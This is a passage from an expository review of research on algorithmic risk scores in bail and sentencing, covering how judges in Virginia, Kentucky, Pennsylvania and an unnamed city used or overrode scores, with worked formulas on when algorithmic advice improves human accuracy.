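In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so the guidelines recommended an alternative such as probation for those who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how judges used the scores.

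People who score just below the cut-off for recommended diversion are almost identical in risk to people just above it, so a jump in sentences at that point must come from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% shorter. The recommendations clearly influenced judges, although they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion under the guidelines.

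Stevenson and Doleac measured the reform's total effect by comparing offenders it covered with offenders it left out, before and after it took effect. As in Dane County, judges had become harsher with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers, but total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should in theory reduce crime. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

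One of the three explanations considered was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. But incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against this explanation.

Another possibility was that the score predicted reoffending poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, and a model that Stevenson and Doleac built did no better on that measure. But a score that explains so little of the variation can still be useful. For example, a score that divides people into two equal groups, in which 20% and 35% reoffend, also explains just under 3% of the variation, and a court would want to know which group a defendant was in. The Virginia score did sort many defendants by risk, but judges may already have known much of the information it provided.

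The explanation with the most support was age. Young people reoffend more, so the instrument gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with the recommendations and compared it with what judges did:

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | Actual | Full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
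| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Judges who are lenient with young defendants give up much of the crime reduction that a risk score could bring, and they may do so knowingly. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research probably overestimated how often judges mispredict, because some apparent mistakes were deliberate choices. This directly challenges Kleinberg and colleagues. The challenge is weaker for bail than for sentencing, where blame is a legitimate consideration, but Stevenson and Doleac expect a reluctance to jail teenagers to affect bail decisions too.

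The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that it would have raised reoffending slightly. They also point out that the simulation assumes imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This shortcut makes algorithms look good if judges have relevant information that the score leaves out.

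Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but their actual sentences got shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges politically, because they could cite it if someone given a lenient sentence reoffended. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has far worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would have been harmless.

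### Judges who override the score

The evidence from Dane County and Virginia does not settle whether judges are right to depart from a score. Angelova and colleagues studied this question using data on 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, which has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The version of the tool they studied, in use from 2016 to early 2020, scored defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

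A judge may override a score simply because they prefer to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 85% with the lowest scores. A lenient judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would perform the same as the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The online participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment were no better than chance at choosing when to defer to a program, so the judges had no obvious advantage over them in this respect.

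The other 10%, only about six of the 62 judges, beat the algorithm. A few in a group of 62 might appear to do so by luck, although Angelova and colleagues allowed for sampling error in their estimate. These judges were similar to the rest in age, experience, politics and release rates. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The skilled judges also overrode the score about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference in skill seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group of judges using only the algorithm's inputs, so any gap between the judges and their model had to come from something else. The skilled judges did better than their model, and the unskilled judges did worse than theirs.

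Unskilled judges erred partly because they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to pretrial officers' warnings about, for example, a threat to a victim. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as more important in setting bail than skilled judges did. Skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

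These results are compatible with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA, because the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at the PSA's own cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in severity and compared only the ranking. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still come with recommendations that are too harsh.

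Judges in this city usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. With more time and better information, more than six judges might outperform the score, or the others might overreact to the additional irrelevant detail.

### How scores come to be ignored

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult risk scores, with the aim of releasing more low-risk defendants without money bail. The economist Alex Albright compared cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation, which resembles the one for Virginia's sex offenders, is that a mistake does less harm to judges when they can put part of the blame on a recommendation.

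Even so, the reform did not achieve its main aim. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, reports that it did not increase releases overall and that it widened the racial gap, because judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants. A large effect in borderline cases can leave total releases unchanged if few cases are borderline or if judges become stricter in other cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies in a policy brief on how an instrument's effects depend on the way judges use it.

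Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used the risk assessment instrument that courts there introduced in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 of them, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges called the instrument "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The commission's early analysis found that it had no effect on sentences.

Pruss gives three organisational reasons for this. Communication with judges about the tool was poor. Counties had their own habits about when to order a pre-sentence report, the background report the tool was meant to prompt. And the commission had weakened the tool after years of protest. Distrust of algorithms is a poor explanation, since even judges who strongly favoured risk assessment disliked this tool.

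The weakening probably mattered a lot. The state legislature had ordered a risk instrument in 2010, and from 2017 to 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements about its plans, most of them hostile. An early version showed the judge a defendant's score and how it ranked among other offenders' scores. The final version calculates a score from 0 to 18 but doesn't display it. For people at low or high risk, the judge sees a box with the words "Additional Information", which is a suggestion to order a report. For everyone else the box reads "NA". Because low-risk and high-risk defendants get the same label, a judge who ignores it loses little information.

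Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges. If so, indifference to the tool may be even more common among the judges who declined.

### Modest effects and systematic mistakes

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Besides the trial and the Virginia study, they cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which the instruments were associated with lower incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to 30%, a change most reformers would welcome, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk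 of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

"Modest" fairly describes the scores' total effects, but it is less apt for the people whose outcomes they changed. In Virginia, a point or two on a worksheet could shorten a sentence by nearly a quarter. In Dane County, someone rated risky by the PSA was 8 percentage points more likely to face cash bail if their case number was even. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim that judges show no sign of following scores blindly is better supported. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence shrank over time.

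Judges may still have much to gain from better predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues, Rambachan, and Angelova and colleagues all found that judges make avoidable mistakes about risk, but the gains they estimate come from replacing judges' rankings with an algorithm's. The courts in Dane County, Virginia and Kentucky gave judges advice and let them reject it. If most judges reject advice in the wrong cases, we would expect the effects to be small.

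The main dispute is over how many of the judges' apparent mistakes are deliberate. If Stevenson and Doleac are right, many reflect intentional leniency towards the young, and a better score would change little. Angelova and colleagues could test this for bail. If judges were only favouring the young, they should still rank defendants of the same age as well as the algorithm does, so their disadvantage should shrink within a single age group. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues split defendants by age, race, education and the severity of the charge, and also when they counted only violent arrests. This suggests that most of the overrides in the city they studied were errors of prediction. Virginia's judges, however, were sentencing people for crimes already committed, and their leniency towards the young may well have been deliberate.

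## What advice can add when the accuracy advantage is small

In the 2018 experiment, COMPAS was right about 3 percentage points more often than the average worker. Showing workers its answers could raise their accuracy by more than 3 points if they and the algorithm make different mistakes. It could also lower their accuracy, even though the algorithm is better on average. The result depends on how often the worker and the algorithm disagree, and in which of those cases the worker switches to the algorithm's answer.

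### The gain from advice

Suppose a person and an algorithm answer the same yes-or-no questions. Let b be the share of cases in which only the algorithm is right, and c the share in which only the person is right. Cases that both get right add the same amount to each one's accuracy, so the algorithm's accuracy advantage is b − c.

Suppose also that people change an answer only when the advice contradicts it. One of the two answers must then be right. Let h be the share of correct contradicting advice that the person accepts, and f the share of wrong contradicting advice. Accepting correct advice turns a wrong answer into a right one, and accepting wrong advice does the reverse, so

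gain in accuracy = b × h − c × f

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues use a version of this formula that assumes the person and the algorithm make errors independently. The version written with b and c holds no matter how much the two sets of errors overlap.

Suppose a person is right 62% of the time and an algorithm 65%, like the average worker and COMPAS in 2018. Suppose also that only the algorithm is right in 13% of cases (b) and only the person is right in 10% (c). These values of b and c are invented. Both are then right in 52% of cases and wrong in 25%.

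| How the person treats contradicting advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 100% | 100% | 3.0 points | 65.0% |
| Accepts some, with a little skill | 34% | 20% | 2.4 points | 64.4% |
| Accepts some, at random | 20% | 20% | 0.6 points | 62.6% |
| Accepts wrong advice more readily | 20% | 30% | −0.4 points | 61.6% |
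| Always knows which answer is right | 100% | 0% | 13.0 points | 75.0% |

The rates of 34% and 20% are averages that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets, most of them on medical diagnosis, online reviews and misinformation. Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

gain = f × (b − c) + b × (h − f)

The b − c term is the gain from sometimes following an adviser who is better on average, and the h − f term is the gain from telling correct advice from wrong. When h is 34% and f is 20%, the first gain is 0.6 points and the second is 1.8.

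Someone who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice gains only the 0.6 points. The participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2019 experiment seem to have been in this position, since advice from a program 7.8 points more accurate than they were improved their accuracy by only 1.4 points.

People may also gain little because they are reluctant to take any advice. Berger and colleagues separate this reluctance from poor selection with signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell a signal from noise. In their model, someone who accepts 80% of correct advice and 66% of wrong advice is no better at telling the two apart than someone who accepts 34% and 20%, but is much more willing to change an answer. In the example, the more willing person would gain 3.8 points and end up more accurate than the algorithm.

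### When advice does harm

Advice lowers accuracy when b × h is smaller than c × f. In the example, this happens if the person accepts correct advice less than 77% as readily as wrong advice (10/13 ≈ 0.77). That is worse than choosing at random, but it can happen if the algorithm's errors are persuasive. For example, a worker may correctly guess that a young man with a long record will not reoffend, then defer to a program that predicts he will, as most people would expect.

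Advice can much more easily reduce a person's accuracy when the algorithm is less accurate than the person. Suppose the person is right 65% of the time and the algorithm 62%, with only the algorithm right in 10% of cases (b) and only the person right in 13% (c). Accepting a fifth of the algorithm's advice at random when the two disagree lowers the person's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. But someone who accepts 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice in those cases still gains 0.8 points.

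The formula works less well for percentage estimates, because the size of each improvement matters as well as the number of improvements. In the earlier data that Noti and Chen examined, people's first answers were closer to the outcome slightly more often than the model's were, but the model's average reward was higher because the reward penalizes large errors heavily.

### Overlapping errors and complementarity

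The accuracy advantage determines the difference between b and c, but not how large each one is. In the next table, the accuracies stay at 62% and 65%, and only the overlap between the errors changes.

| Overlap of errors | b | c | Gain, accepting 20% at random | Gain, accepting 34% and 20% | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right whenever the person is | 3% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
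| Example above | 13% | 10% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 13.0 |
| Independent errors | 24.7% | 21.7% | 0.6 | 4.1 | 24.7 |

The overlap between a person's errors and the algorithm's doesn't affect the accuracy of someone who accepts advice at random, but it matters a lot for someone with a little skill at telling good advice from bad, because that skill helps only when the person and the algorithm disagree. If their errors are independent, a person who switches to the algorithm's answer in 34% of disagreements where it is right and 20% where it is wrong reaches 66.1% accuracy and beats the algorithm. This is complementarity, meaning that a person and an algorithm do better together than either does alone.

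*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an exact test of complementarity for people who change their answers only when they disagree with the algorithm. The algorithm must be right more often than wrong when the person gives way, and the person must be right more often than wrong when overriding it. In the worked example, the person with the 34% and 20% rates overrides the algorithm correctly in 8.0% of all cases and wrongly in 8.6%, and so is slightly less accurate than the algorithm.

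Campagner and colleagues then examined seven sets of clinical data and found complementarity in three. In one of the other four, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated program. When they disagreed with the program and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77% with the program, but the program alone was 80% accurate.

The program was more accurate than the doctors in all four failures and a little less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong program discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation well, because in every failure the doctors rejected more than half of the correct advice that contradicted them, which looks like too little reliance on the program. A larger accuracy advantage also makes complementarity harder by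 arithmetic alone, because the person is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements.

People can also misjudge how much new information the advice contains. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats advice as fresh evidence even where it repeats what they already know. In the model, when this overlap is high, the person and the algorithm together cannot outperform both the person alone and the algorithm alone. When the overlap is moderate, they can do so only if the algorithm is neither too weak nor too strong. Green and Chen's participants may have made this mistake with prior arrests, which the score had already counted.

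*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current AI models on real-world forecasting questions and found that their errors did not relate to people's errors in the way needed for people and models together to outperform either alone. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

### Combining the crowd's answers with COMPAS

The 2018 crowdworkers never saw a COMPAS score, so their answers can show how much accuracy an ideal combination of the two might have gained. Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS alone was right for 16.2% of the 1,000 Broward defendants, the crowd of 20 alone for 15.9%, both for 49.0% and neither for 18.9%. These shares differ a little from those for the original majority vote, probably because Tan and colleagues counted a tie among the workers as a prediction of reoffending.

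The accuracy advantage was only 0.3 points, although the crowd and COMPAS disagreed about almost a third of the defendants. Anyone who could always tell which was right when they disagreed would have reached 81% accuracy.

Tan and colleagues tried several ways of using the disagreements between the two scores. They averaged the scores with the best weights they could find, trained models on both scores and the facts about each defendant, and trained other models to predict which score to trust. They tested each version on defendants who were not in its training data.

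| Forecast, all defendants | AUC |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.71 |
| Crowd, race not stated | 0.72 |
| Random choice between these two scores | 0.72 |
| Best combination | 0.74 |
| Perfect choice between the scores | 0.85 |

The best combination scored 0.02 higher than the crowd, but results varied by about 0.03 from one test sample to another. For defendants on whom the crowd and COMPAS disagreed, the best model had an AUC of 0.60. A model that used the crowd's votes and the facts about each defendant, but not COMPAS, reached 0.59.

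The combinations failed because the crowd and COMPAS relied on much the same information, mainly prior convictions and age. Both were right on the easy cases. Defendants whom both correctly rated as high risk had an average of 7.9 prior convictions and were about 30 years old. Those whom both correctly rated as low risk had an average of 0.3 prior convictions and were about 41.

When COMPAS and the crowd disagreed, COMPAS tended to give the higher risk rating to people with no prior convictions, and the crowd to people over 32 with two to five. Within each of these groups, those who reoffended looked much like those who didn't, so a model had almost no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

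Tan and colleagues offer several possible reasons: errors in the arrest records, inexperienced workers, too few facts about each defendant, or an outcome that nobody can predict well. They also had only about 300 disagreements to learn from. They expected judges in real cases to contribute more because judges have more context. That is reasonable, but it can't be tested with the Broward answers.

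### A second person in place of advice

If people are bad at deciding when to accept advice, a court could avoid asking them to. Berger and colleagues propose a method that they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an algorithm judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie.

At least one person always supports the final answer, but nobody has to decide whether to trust the algorithm.

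In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tiebreaker method with ordinary advice. Their rearrest data came from the workers in Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania experiment who answered before seeing the score. On these data, the tiebreaker method was 5.8 points more accurate than advice (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1). Across all ten datasets combined, it was 4.45 points more accurate.

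Raising accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in the rearrest cases took an average of 1.38 people per case, or 380 additional judgments per 1,000 cases. That is one more correct prediction for every six or seven additional judgments. Across the ten datasets, the share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 20% to 49%.

On the rearrest data, the tiebreaker method's gain over advice came mostly from weak forecasters. When the first person was among the least accurate third of workers, the tiebreaker method beat advice by 11.5 points. The lead was 3.2 points for the middle third and 0.4 for the most accurate third, and the latter could easily be chance. This pattern makes sense because a weak forecaster hands the disputed cases to someone who is usually more accurate.

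Tiebreakers sided with the algorithm far more often than advised people did. Averaged over the ten datasets, tiebreakers backed the algorithm in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, while advised people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice. Siding with the algorithm more often was worthwhile because the algorithms were right 77% of the time. With the tiebreakers' rates, the gain in the worked example would be 3.9 points instead of 2.4, though tiebreakers would probably do worse on rearrest because these averages come from easier tasks.

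Berger and colleagues paired answers that people had given alone, so nobody in these comparisons served as a tiebreaker. Someone who saw a case only after a disagreement would know that it was a hard one and might decide differently.

The Pennsylvania data also provide little evidence about what advice adds when the model's accuracy advantage is small, because the workers there were about 9 points less accurate than the model even with its advice. Adding 5.8 points would still leave them less accurate than the model.

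A companion study, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, comes closer to the 2018 comparison. Berger and colleagues combined the original crowdworkers' answers with a logistic regression that used only age and prior offences. If p is a person's accuracy, q is the algorithm's, and everyone errs independently, the method's accuracy is

pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

At accuracies of 62% and 65%, this gives 69%, better than either alone. In practice, the method was less accurate than the regression alone, though it beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 points and used 44% fewer human judgments.

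Overlapping errors explain the difference. When predicting rearrest from a short description, the workers agreed with the two-factor regression slightly more than with one another, after allowing for agreement by chance. This did not happen in any of the other five datasets in the study.

### From parity to uselessness

In the 2018 study, untrained people predicted reoffending as well as a risk score did. This result seemed so damaging because, as Lin and colleagues explain, the main reason for using these scores is the belief that they predict better than unaided people. But the result rules out any benefit to judges only if laypeople are good stand-ins for judges, equally accurate forecasters make the same errors, and a score can improve nothing except accuracy.

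Judges see far more information than the participants did, which could make their predictions better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful information that an algorithm lacks, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as fatigue or an irrelevant impression of the defendant.

The evidence on judges suggests that noise is often a problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. If a judge predicts less accurately than the crowdworkers, the score's advantage over that judge is larger than 3 points. For the few judges who already beat an algorithm, that advantage may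 be negative.

The assumption about errors is plainly false. Equal accuracy means only that b equals c, and the formula then becomes

gain = b × (h − f)

If b is 16%, roughly its value for COMPAS and the crowd, acceptance rates of 34% and 20% would add 2.2 points even with no accuracy advantage. The crowd and COMPAS also differed in the types of error they made. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the crowd correctly classified 68% of reoffenders and 64% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 62% and 69% for COMPAS.

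The argument still applies to some extent to people who know only what the score already uses. They need some way to tell which disagreements with the score to concede, and Tan and colleagues' modeling found almost nothing in the Broward descriptions that would help. A judge would need relevant information from outside the file, or a better sense of the algorithm's weaknesses than most participants have shown. A trial the size of the PSA study in Dane County could not reliably detect even a real gain of 2 points.

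A score could also make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. A formula gives the same score to two people with the same recorded facts, while human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random. Judges also tend to alternate between approvals and refusals, as if a refusal were due after several approvals. Defendants have a reasonable claim to equal treatment even if it doesn't raise average accuracy.

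Because a formula is consistent, its mistakes affect the same kinds of people every time. These mistakes are at least easier to find and correct than those of a judge whose standards vary. But the score makes decisions more consistent only if judges respond to it in similar ways, and court records show that they often don't.

Advice may also provide better-calibrated probabilities, a benefit that comparing yes-or-no accuracy does not measure. Bansak found that ordinary models were about as accurate as the crowd but gave much better probabilities. Suppose half of a group has a 5% risk of reoffending and the other half has a 35% risk. Predicting "no" for everyone would be most accurate, so if a judge and a score both did this, b and c would be zero and the formula would show no gain. Yet a judge who detains people above a 20% risk would change the decision for half the group after learning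 each person's risk. This benefit depends on the stated risks being right, which few studies of deployed instruments have checked.

A risk score used as advice adds work, because the judge must still read the file and make the decision. A score saves labour only if it replaces a human judgment, as it does when the tiebreaker method replaces a three-person panel. A court that now uses one judge per case would need more human judgments under that method.
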